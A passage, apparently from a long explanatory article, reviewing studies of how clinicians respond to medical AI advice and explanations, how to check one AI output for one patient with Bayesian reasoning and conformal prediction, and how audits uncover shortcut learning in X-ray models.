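An explanation could help with both abilities, by making good advice more convincing and bad advice easier to recognise. In the best-known test, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*) showed clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or COPD (a chronic lung disease) was to be the cause. Their accuracy without AI was 73%.

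*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' own institution, the University of Michigan, describes a study with 457 participants. Half saw only the AI's ratings, and the other half also saw heat maps. Some of the ratings came from models that the researchers had trained to be biased.

| AI's output | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
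| Sound model, rating only | +2.9 |
| Sound model, rating and heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, rating only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, rating and heat map | −9.1 |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps showed this by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density. In one X-ray shown by the university, the highlighted areas are on the bones, outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

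People usually recommend heat maps for this kind of case. The model had learned a shortcut, the map revealed it, and the clinicians were qualified to see that bones are the wrong place to look for pneumonia. Yet the maps recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, a difference small enough to be chance. Sarah Jabbour's account is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies. A coloured collarbone could mean that the rating is worthless, or just that heat maps are imprecise, and clinicians who have seen many blurry maps may well assume the latter.

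We can also use the table to work out what share of outputs would have to be as bad as the biased ones to cancel the benefit of the sound model. That share is 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, with ratings alone, and 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%, with heat maps. So the maps may have been worth having overall, but they were poor at alerting doctors to biased outputs.

Heat maps did even worse in a small survey. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 participants, mostly physicians, X-rays with eight kinds of explanation or none. Half of the AI's diagnoses were wrong. Across all methods, participants trusted 50% of the AI's false diagnoses, and they made the most false diagnoses themselves when shown heat maps. They liked the combination of a box around the suspicious area and a written report best, rating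 it 4.18 out of 5 for understandability. But even with this combination, 32% of their diagnoses were false and 20% were partly false. Each method was tested with only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis, so the ranking may partly depend on which X-rays were harder.

A study of skin disease in Nature Medicine, published in August 2026, goes further. The lead author was Xuhai "Orson" Xu, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. As HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports, clinicians performed best and resisted wrong advice most when they saw only the prediction, with no explanation at all. (They also relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation before making up their own minds.)

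### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A citation ought to be easier to check than a heat map, since the doctor can read the passage. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with CORA, a system that searches medical texts and gives an LLM's answer together with the passages the LLM used. The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in the same way:

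1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. She saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, and rated each passage as supporting the answer or not.
3. She kept her own answer or changed it.

CORA made enough errors of its own in this study, so the researchers didn't plant any. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 final answers, 110 corrected an initial mistake and 23 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

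Chanda and colleagues then looked at the questions on which either CORA or the physician was right, but not both. When CORA was right, physicians switched to its answer in 64.3% of cases. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 64.6%. Both percentages should ideally be 100, though physicians who simply deferred to the machine would have scored near 0 on the second. The picture changes when the cases are split by whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

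| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Support was on average a good reason to switch, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases in the left column. But the other 23 cases looked the same to the physicians, who gave up a correct answer in 15 of them. A passage can't really support a wrong answer, but it can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. Chanda and colleagues think such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation.

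The study doesn't quite prove this. The resistance figure rests on 23 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already convinced by it may have rated the passages more generously. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomly pair right and wrong answers with good and bad citations. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and none that simply reconsidered the questions.

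The physicians also had fewer ways to check than they would at work, because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks and asked the physicians not to look anything up. The study tested how well doctors can judge a passage on its own. A doctor who opens the whole guideline may find the missing exception a page later.

### Brain scans, sleep recordings and X-rays

Explanations did help in a study of brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees look for bleeding on 50 head CTs. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice, and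 improved their accuracy and confidence, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

The study has since appeared in The Lancet Digital Health. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that the study's AI was right on 80% of the scans. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading alone. A reader who gets 80% right alone would get about 88% right with that help. The annotated advice didn't save a significant amount of time.

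The factor of 1.84 applies only to correct advice, so it doesn't measure how annotations affect resistance to wrong advice. The finding in the title of the 2024 version, that rejecting good advice did more harm than accepting bad advice, depends partly on how often the AI was right. If the AI is right on 40 of 50 scans, a doctor who rejects 15% of its correct predictions and accepts 40% of its wrong ones makes 6 errors by rejecting and 4 by accepting, even though she is much worse at resisting wrong advice than at accepting correct advice. If the AI were right on only half the scans, the same rates would produce about 4 errors by rejecting and 10 by accepting.

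The sleep study is much smaller but closer to real work. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, worked with eight professionals who mark *arousals*, brief disruptions of sleep visible in the brain's electrical activity. Each scored about twelve hours of recordings, some without AI, some with an AI that only marked events, and some with a transparent version that also showed the AI's confidence, its threshold, and the signals that had contributed most around each event.

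When the scorers worked alone first and then reviewed their work with the AI, the transparent version improved their marking of single events by a median of about 30% compared with the version without explanations. It also took longer. Most of the scorers preferred having the AI's help from the start, which was faster, and seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

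Part of the comparison used the same clinical standard that supplied the AI's training labels, so scorers who agree with the AI more often will tend to score better, whether or not their judgement has improved. Kraft and colleagues also compared the scorers with a consensus of several experts, which is a useful second test. But experts at different institutions often mark the same recording differently, which is a problem throughout this field.

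Kraft and colleagues also summarise an X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues (2024), which compared two kinds of explanation. *Local* explanations pointed out features of the X-ray being diagnosed, while *global* ones used typical examples of the diagnosis. Radiologists who got local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice, largely without noticing the influence. Being more receptive helps only when the advice is right, and Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that heat maps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

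### When an explanation gives the doctor something to check

Many of these results make sense if we consider whether the explanation points the doctor to evidence about the patient that she can examine herself, as a marked clot on a CT scan does. The annotations on the head CTs and the marked arousals in the sleep recordings both did this.

The heat map gave clinicians a reason to distrust the biased pneumonia model's rating, but no better clue to what was wrong with the patient. CORA's passages fall between evidence about the model and evidence about the patient. A physician can check that a passage exists and is on topic, but often needs to know the answer already to see that it doesn't settle the question.

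Written reasons may work better if they come in small steps. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists LLM answers in different formats. Radiologists made the best diagnoses and relied on the advice more appropriately when it included step-by-step reasoning. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when given a differential diagnosis, a kind of list doctors use every day. One plausible reason is that a radiologist can compare "there is fluid at the base of the lung" with the image, while a list of five diseases includes no findings to compare. The steps don't necessarily reflect how the LLM reached its answer, as the planted hints showed.

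This account doesn't explain the skin disease study, where clinicians also worked with images but did best without explanations. A mark on a skin photograph may show doctors little that they haven't already seen, but this is a guess.

### Juniors gain more, but not always

Less experienced doctors often benefit more from AI advice because they have more errors to correct. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind them, including interactions between factors. Junior clinicians became more confident and significantly more accurate. Senior clinicians also became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. The juniors may have gained mainly from the recommended dose rather than the reasons for it.

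But Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in a randomized trial with 111 medical students (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' accuracy, and correct ones didn't improve it significantly compared with no explanation. Because beginners know the least, they have the most to learn from a good explanation but also the most trouble rejecting a bad one. Whether explanations help them overall probably depends on how often the system is wrong and how easily they can check it.

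Senior doctors refuse advice more often. In the ear study, professors accepted 66% of the suggestions they had initially disagreed with, while senior residents accepted 84% and juniors 80%. When professors refused, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents. The professors were much better at choosing when to refuse, but because the AI was so accurate, they would still have done better to refuse less often.

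*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a similar pattern across many studies. Experienced clinicians as a group trust AI less than juniors, who also have more to gain from it, but individual clinicians often can't tell a correct recommendation from a wrong one. The review also found that explanations often worked as intended, increasing trust in very good systems and reducing it in error-prone ones, but sometimes made clinicians accept more wrong advice.

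Clinicians' stated trust in a recommendation is a poor guide to whether they accept it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study in which most participants were nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which dermatologists classified skin images and mostly relied on their own judgement. The dermatologists were specialists doing a familiar visual task, while the pilot's participants read short primary care cases. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians varied in how they responded to explanations even when they all did the same task, estimating the age of a pregnancy from images.

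Whether a doctor should overrule an AI also depends on the kind of error she suspects. In the skin disease study, the AI did better than humans when the signs of disease were subtle, while humans did better when an image had atypical features or irrelevant objects in it. A doctor is therefore well placed to overrule an AI that has reacted to a ruler beside a mole, but is more likely to be mistaken if she rejects its advice about a faint pattern.

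### How far these numbers carry over to a hospital

Almost all of these experiments used written cases or stored images. The doctors couldn't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, which are the usual ways to find out that a diagnosis is wrong, so the results understate how well doctors catch errors at work. But the doctors also had no patients waiting and no alarms interrupting them, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

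Planted errors are also more frequent than real ones should be. Wagner and Schlippe's AI was wrong half the time, and the AI in the brain scan study was wrong on one scan in five. Errors this frequent may make doctors more suspicious than they would be after 200 correct outputs in a row, when they have little reason to study the next one closely. In practice, doctors using a better system could therefore be less likely to reject a wrong result. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the study by Chanda and colleagues, which used the system's own mistakes, deserves extra weight.

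Finally, the models in these studies are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and CORA's answers in the physician study came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model from 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes. On the dermatology questions that Chanda and colleagues used to compare models, CORA was right 93.0% of the time with GPT-5, while the version the physicians used was right on 86.4% of the questions eligible for their study. With GPT-5, a doctor would therefore have roughly half as many errors to catch. But the remaining errors are probably on harder questions, which the doctor is also less likely to get right, so she may catch a smaller share of them.

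## What can a clinician check for one patient?

Unlike most participants in these experiments, a doctor at work can gather new evidence and correct a wrong entry in the record. A *case check* uses these advantages to test one output for one patient. It has six steps:

1. Write down your own judgement before looking at the output.
2. Confirm that the main inputs are right and current.
3. Find out whether anyone tested the system on patients like this one.
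4. Treat the output as a test result, which raises or lowers a probability.
5. Look for a finding or a further test that would settle the matter.
6. Record the decision and the reason for it.

Several trials bear on the first step. The case for the others rests more on arithmetic, examples and common sense.

### Judging before looking

If a doctor writes down a diagnosis and a rough probability before she sees the AI's answer, she has an opinion formed independently of it. Once she has read "pneumonia, 85%", she can no longer find out what she would have concluded without it.

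It is unclear whether a clinician is more accurate if she records her own answer before seeing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's results together with the image, and the other had to enter provisional answers first. Radiologists in the second group took no longer, rarely changed a provisional answer, and agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the group that followed it more closely gained only slightly in accuracy because it also followed the AI's errors. For critical or life-threatening findings, the order made little difference.

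The skin disease preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, also compared the two orders. The final accuracy of the 153 primary care physicians did not depend on the order. But more of them counted as "deferential", meaning that they got cases right only when the AI did, if they saw the AI's answer first. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, for physicians who also got an explanation written by an LLM. This measure of deference is rough, because each physician saw only two or three wrong AI answers. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so many would have missed those cases even if they had ignored the AI.

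In a trial with 70 American clinicians, seeing the AI's opinion first was, if anything, better than seeing it second. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it second, and 75% without it. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group was 8.9 points ahead, which is less likely to be chance.

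The LLM alone scored close to 90% on these cases, so anything that made clinicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Clinicians gain most from judging a case first when the AI may well be wrong, which is the situation a case check is meant for.

The LLM's diagnosis should be independent of the clinician's, too. In the AI-second group, clinicians pasted their own answers into the LLM along with the case. Everett and colleagues later examined a sample of 58 cases and found that the LLM's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the prompt included them, compared with 3% when it did not. Instructing the LLM to disregard the clinician's answers did not always work. A doctor who wants a second opinion from an LLM should therefore give it the findings and leave out her own diagnosis.

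Committing to an answer can also make it psychologically harder to revise. *The Devil's Advocate*, an experiment with 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine, starts from the idea that advice given after a doctor has decided makes a contradiction more obvious and can feel like a threat, especially to senior experts. This might help explain why the veterinary radiologists so rarely changed their minds. A doctor may find it easier to revise an estimate such as "embolism, about 20%" than a firm "this is not an embolism".

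### Are the inputs right?

A system can weigh thousands of values correctly and still give a bad result because one of them is wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the LLM described a patient as having a fever. A clinician noticed that the case description gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold for fever of 100.4 °F (38 °C), and the LLM then corrected its description.

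Some wrong inputs look normal. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians, cites a finding that these devices miss low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Any AI that uses the reading also takes in its error. If a patient looks more breathless than the reading would explain, the doctor can measure the oxygen directly in a blood sample from an artery.

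A clinician can't check all 5,000 values, so she has to choose which to check. Sensible choices are the patient's identity, the time of the latest measurements, any diagnosis that staff may have copied from an old note, and any value that doesn't fit the patient she is examining. A list of the model's top features is useful here even if it doesn't quite reflect how the model reached its diagnosis, because she is only using it to decide which facts to verify.

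If she finds an error, she should correct it and run the system again. Subtracting the affected feature's bar from the score is not enough, as the lactate example showed. If the output hardly moves after the correction, the error did little harm in this case.

### Were patients like this one in the tests?

A published accuracy figure measures how well the AI performed on the patients in the study. Abdelqader and colleagues advise clinicians to ask where those patients came from, how ill they were, how common the disease was among them, and whether the researchers reported results separately by age, sex, ethnicity and other illnesses. Models that diagnose skin disease, for example, do worse on dark skin if they were trained mostly on light skin. A child, a pregnant woman or someone with a pacemaker may be unlike anyone in the test data.

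The doctor should also check what the system predicts. "Sepsis" may mean that a patient met a clinical definition, that a doctor wrote the word in the notes, or that the hospital billed for it. Each choice produces a different model, but an alert from any of them may show only the word "sepsis".

Clinicians often won't be able to get the answers. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an analysis of AI devices cleared by the FDA, the American regulator, which found that most got clearance based on past records from a single site, with little information about the patients. The output may still be right for a patient outside the tested groups, but its error rate is unknown, so the doctor should give it less weight.

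### From 10% to 41%

Suppose the system has a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86, as in the made-up example at the start. Before seeing the output, the doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the patient has the disease. This is the *prior probability*. She can update it with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease):

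$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The *likelihood ratio* is how often a result occurs in patients with the disease divided by how often it occurs in patients without it. A positive output occurs in 88% of patients with the disease and 14% of those without it, so the ratio is 0.88 / 0.14 ≈ 6.3. For a negative output, the ratio is 0.12 / 0.86 ≈ 0.14.

A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. A positive output multiplies these odds by 6.3, which gives 0.70. She converts the odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, so the probability is 0.70 / 1.70 = 41%.

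| Probability before | After a positive output | After a negative output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 41% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 81% | 8.5% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% |

The same positive output can mean a probable false alarm or a near certainty, depending on how likely the patient was to have the disease beforehand. If that probability was 80%, a negative output still leaves it above one in three, so it would be dangerous to send the patient home on that output alone.

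The top row is typical of screening. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* estimates results for a population in which 0.6% of the women screened have cancer. If an AI read the mammograms before a radiologist, the readers would call back 20.8% of the women, and only 2.7% of those called back would have cancer. If a human read them first instead, the readers would call back 16.8%, and 3.0% of those would have cancer.

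The table treats every positive output alike, although a score far above the threshold is usually stronger evidence than one just over it. If the developers have published likelihood ratios for several ranges of the score, the doctor should use those.

### The same facts, counted twice

Bayes' rule in this form assumes that the output adds evidence the doctor has not already used, which is often untrue when the system reads the whole record.

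In an extreme case, the system flags exactly those patients who have had a recent operation. The probability for a patient with a recent operation is then 41%. The doctor knows about the operation and has already raised her estimate from 10% to 41%. If she then applies the formula to the alert, she gets 81%. The true probability is still 41%, because the alert gave her no new information.

To avoid this, she can start from the rate of disease among the patients the system normally assesses, update it with the system's output, and then make a rough adjustment for whatever the system could not have known, such as how the patient looks or what a relative has just told her. It also helps to calculate twice, once from the general rate and once from her own estimate. If both results would lead her to do the same thing, the overlap doesn't affect her decision.

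A doctor should handle a calibrated risk such as 19.9% differently, because it already includes the general rate of disease and everything else the model learned from the record. She shouldn't combine it with a prior based on that same record. She should consider only information she has that the model didn't use.

### Settling the matter, and writing it down

At 41%, the disease is too likely to dismiss but not likely enough to treat without further thought. The doctor now needs evidence from a different source, such as an ultrasound after an ECG alert.

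The clinician should look for a test whose result could change what she does. Abdelqader and colleagues' first question about any AI tool is "What decision does it change?" They describe a nurse paged at two in the morning because a program has flagged possible sepsis in a patient who has no fever and seems well. It is the third such alert of the shift. The alert doesn't help if nobody can say what should be done differently because of it. If a raised lactate level would lead to antibiotics, measuring lactate is a better use of the next ten minutes than studying the program's score.

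The record of the decision can be short, but it should contain the system's output, the doctor's estimate before she saw it, any input she corrected, what she did and why. If she decided against the system (an *override*), the reason matters because "normal ultrasound" is evidence that the alert was false, while "patient looks well" is much weaker evidence. Abdelqader and colleagues point out that clinicians are accountable both when they follow an AI and when they overrule it. They also want hospitals to monitor override patterns, since some faults become visible only across many patients.

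### A list that is right nine times out of ten

Some systems report how uncertain their output is, so the doctor doesn't have to judge this alone. A probability conveys the uncertainty to some extent, but it may be badly calibrated. *Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a list of diagnoses and guarantees how often such lists include the correct one.

The developers need a model and a set of patients whose diagnoses they know and whose data were not used to train the model. Suppose they have 999 such patients and want a guarantee of 90%.

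1. For each patient, they take the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. If the model gave it 70%, the patient's error score is 0.30.
2. They sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest. Say it is 0.93.
3. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis whose error score would be 0.93 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 7%.

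The new patient's correct diagnosis has an error score too, though nobody knows it yet. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, this score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 900 of those places, the correct diagnosis gets onto the list. If *C*(*X*) is the list for a patient with data *X*, and *Y* is the correct diagnosis, then

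$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 0.90$$

Remarkably, this holds even if the model is poor. A poor model just produces long lists.

The 90% is an average over all patients, though, and the rate may be much lower for some groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have typical symptoms, and their lists include the correct diagnosis 95% of the time. For the other 100, who have unusual symptoms, the rate is only 45%. Overall, 855 + 45 = 900 lists include the correct diagnosis, so the guarantee holds, but the list for a patient with unusual symptoms is more likely to miss the correct diagnosis than to include it. Developers can calibrate separately for such a group if they have thought of it and have enough patients in it.

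The guarantee also fails under *dataset shift*, when the new patients differ from those used for calibration. If a hospital opens a specialist clinic where half the patients have unusual symptoms, the lists there will include the correct diagnosis only 70% of the time (the average of 95% and 45%), but the display will still show 90%. The hospital can recalibrate with recent patients, but only once it knows their diagnoses.

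### When the system leaves the case to a doctor

A system can also hand over cases to a clinician when its output is uncertain, for example whenever its list has more than one entry. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) studied a simpler version of this, using chest X-rays to recognise signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure that doctors often miss. The AI's output counted as uncertain when the probability it gave for ARDS was between about 36% and 64%.

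| Who decides | Accuracy | X-rays a physician has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% | All |
| AI alone | 84.7% | None |
| Physician, or the AI if the physician is unsure | 82.4% | All |
| AI, or a physician if the AI is unsure | 86.9% | 20.8% |
| Weighted average of both | 87.1% | All |

Deferring to physicians when the AI was unsure worked because they were more accurate than the AI on those images (69.8% versus 59.6%). Deferring to the AI when physicians were unsure gained little because they called themselves unsure on only 5.6% of the images, though they were wrong on about 19%.

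Farzaneh and colleagues combined separate readings of 414 X-rays from 115 patients at one hospital, so nobody worked with the system itself. The confidence intervals for most of the strategies overlap. The averages also imply that the AI was confident and wrong on 7 in every 100 X-rays, which no physician would look at under this arrangement. These make up about half of the remaining errors.

Showing people an AI's uncertainty and letting them decide works less predictably. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* found that, in a mock task, an AI that displayed its uncertainty made pharmacists more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription that the AI had advised them to accept. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people an AI's answers to visual puzzles along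 with its probabilities, and they solved 60.5% of the puzzles. The researchers later calculated from the same people's answers that a simple rule of taking the AI's answer when it was clearly confident, and the person's otherwise, would have solved 69.5%. The rule did better because it followed the AI's correct answers more often, though it would have corrected slightly fewer of the wrong ones. On logic questions, written explanations helped people recover from the AI's errors more often than probabilities did, so the best kind of signal may well depend on the task.

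### A traffic light beside the diagnosis

AI training alone had not protected the 44 physicians who took a 20-hour course. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested nudges that doctors see when making a decision. The 72 physicians in this trial, all with AI training, assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

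Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical test questions and a rating, with a traffic light, of the recommendation in front of them. The rating was based on the average confidence of three LLMs. According to the trial's registration, as copied by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself, so one of the three came from the same source as the recommendations.

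Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. That is a useful effect for a small addition to the screen. But Qazi and colleagues tested both cues together, so their separate effects are unknown, and the study is still a preprint.

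The planted errors probably also made the traffic light look more reliable than it is. People had inserted them on purpose, so the three LLMs had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. Even GPT-5.1 was rating advice that it presumably would not have given in that form. If an LLM makes a mistake on its own, the next LLM may accept it too.

### How much a second model adds

Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question about a disease, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. The doctor trusts the answer when the models agree and investigates when they don't.

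| Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats | How often they agree | Wrong answers among the agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated errors) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 92% | 6.5% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 100% | 10% |

If a second model agrees with the first and their errors are unrelated, the risk of a wrong answer falls from 10% to about 1%. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, the risk falls only to 6.5%, even though the models agree more often and so look more convincing.

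LLMs from different companies can share many errors. In the test with wrong hints, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each followed the hint on at least 74% of the questions, so any two must have given the same wrong answer on at least 48%. Similar training data, a mistaken entry in the record, or a disease that looks like another in its early stages can also lead models to the same error.

A human may be a better checker because people tend to make different mistakes from an AI. In the ARDS study, the AI and the physicians were both unsure about only 1.7% of the X-rays. If their doubts were unrelated, we would expect 1.2%, so they were mostly unsure about different images. In the breast screening study, the odds that a second reader would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from an AI rather than a human. Perhaps the AI's mistakes looked odd to radiologists, while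 a colleague's looked like ones they might have made themselves. A test that measures something else entirely, such as a blood test, is better still because it can't repeat a misreading of an X-ray.

### One patient, six steps

A 62-year-old woman with chronic lung disease comes to an emergency department with breathlessness that began yesterday. The hospital has a system that reads the record and vital signs and flags possible pulmonary embolism, again with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86. About 10% of the breathless patients in this department have one. The patient and all the numbers are invented.

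The doctor forms her own judgement before opening the result. She examines the woman, finds a pulse of 112, an oxygen saturation of 90% and some wheezing, and writes that a chest infection is most likely and that the chance of an embolism is 20%.

A doctor can check the system's inputs against the patient. For example, a system flags a patient, and its top three features are her pulse, her oxygen saturation and a hip operation three weeks ago. The first two match the doctor's new measurements, but she says the hospital cancelled the operation, and she has no scar. The doctor corrects the entry and runs the system again, and it still flags her.

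**Similar patients.** The developers tested the system on emergency patients, many of them women of this age, but they published no separate results for people with chronic lung disease. Such patients often have low oxygen anyway, so the system may well raise more false alarms among them.

**Probability.** The alert raises the probability from 20% to 61%. But the doctor chose 20% rather than 10% because of the pulse and the oxygen, which the system also used, so this counts them twice. Starting from the department's 10%, she gets 41%, or 25% if the specificity is only 0.70 in people with lung disease. She would order a scan at any of these values, so she stops calculating.

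A further test, a CT scan with contrast dye, shows a clot in an artery of the right lung. The doctor and the radiologist can both see it.

The clinician writes down her estimate of 20%, the alert, the cancelled operation, the scan result and the treatment. She also asks someone to correct the entry for the operation in the main record, because it could mislead the next doctor or program.

If the system had not flagged the same woman, its negative output would have lowered her probability of a clot from 20% to 3.4%, and the doctor might reasonably have treated the infection and sent her home. But the system misses 12 of every 100 patients with a clot. If she was one of them, the first four steps would not have revealed the clot. Only the further test could have, and the negative output would have made the doctor less likely to order it.

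The steps would also miss a shortcut, such as the system reacting to the type of monitor used in the resuscitation room, where staff take the sickest patients. Every input would be correct, and the rerun would give the same result. The calculation would also be wrong if either of its two accuracy figures were wrong. If a software update had reduced the sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.70, a negative output would leave a probability of 8% rather than 3.4%. The doctor would still calculate 3.4%, and she could need years of results from her own patients to notice the error.

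## How do hospitals find errors that no single doctor can see?

A hospital can pool the results of all its doctors, so it may collect within weeks the 181 alerts that would take one doctor almost two years. Its staff can also run a system on thousands of past patients, or ask colleagues in another city to try it on theirs. An *audit* is a planned test over many patients, designed to find where and why a system errs. Measuring accuracy on familiar patients isn't enough, because some of the best-known faults made a system look more accurate than it was.

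### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two sources, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, a source not used in training.

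The test at an outside hospital revealed the fault, and the New York and NIH results suggested its cause. The network's AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, both far lower than on the two combined. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

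A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was wrong on only 14 of 30,450 images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right helped a lot, but most other parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether a pneumonia network would exploit this, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two sources.

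| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC at these two sources | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on X-rays from the sources it was trained on and the worse it scored on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there had pneumonia. Networks trained on a single source did about as well in Indiana as on X-rays from that source, which suggests that mixing two very different sources caused much of the drop in performance.

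An AI can pick up misleading clues even from a single hospital's X-rays. A neural network separated Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without a single error. The researchers understood why only when they looked at the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of machine was a clue to the diagnosis.

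Developers who know about a shortcut can sometimes train a network not to use it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained not to depend on the view, meaning whether the rays pass through the chest from the front or the back. In bedside X-rays of very ill patients, the rays usually pass from front to back. At outside hospitals, this network did better than a standard one.

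### Shortcuts that also work elsewhere

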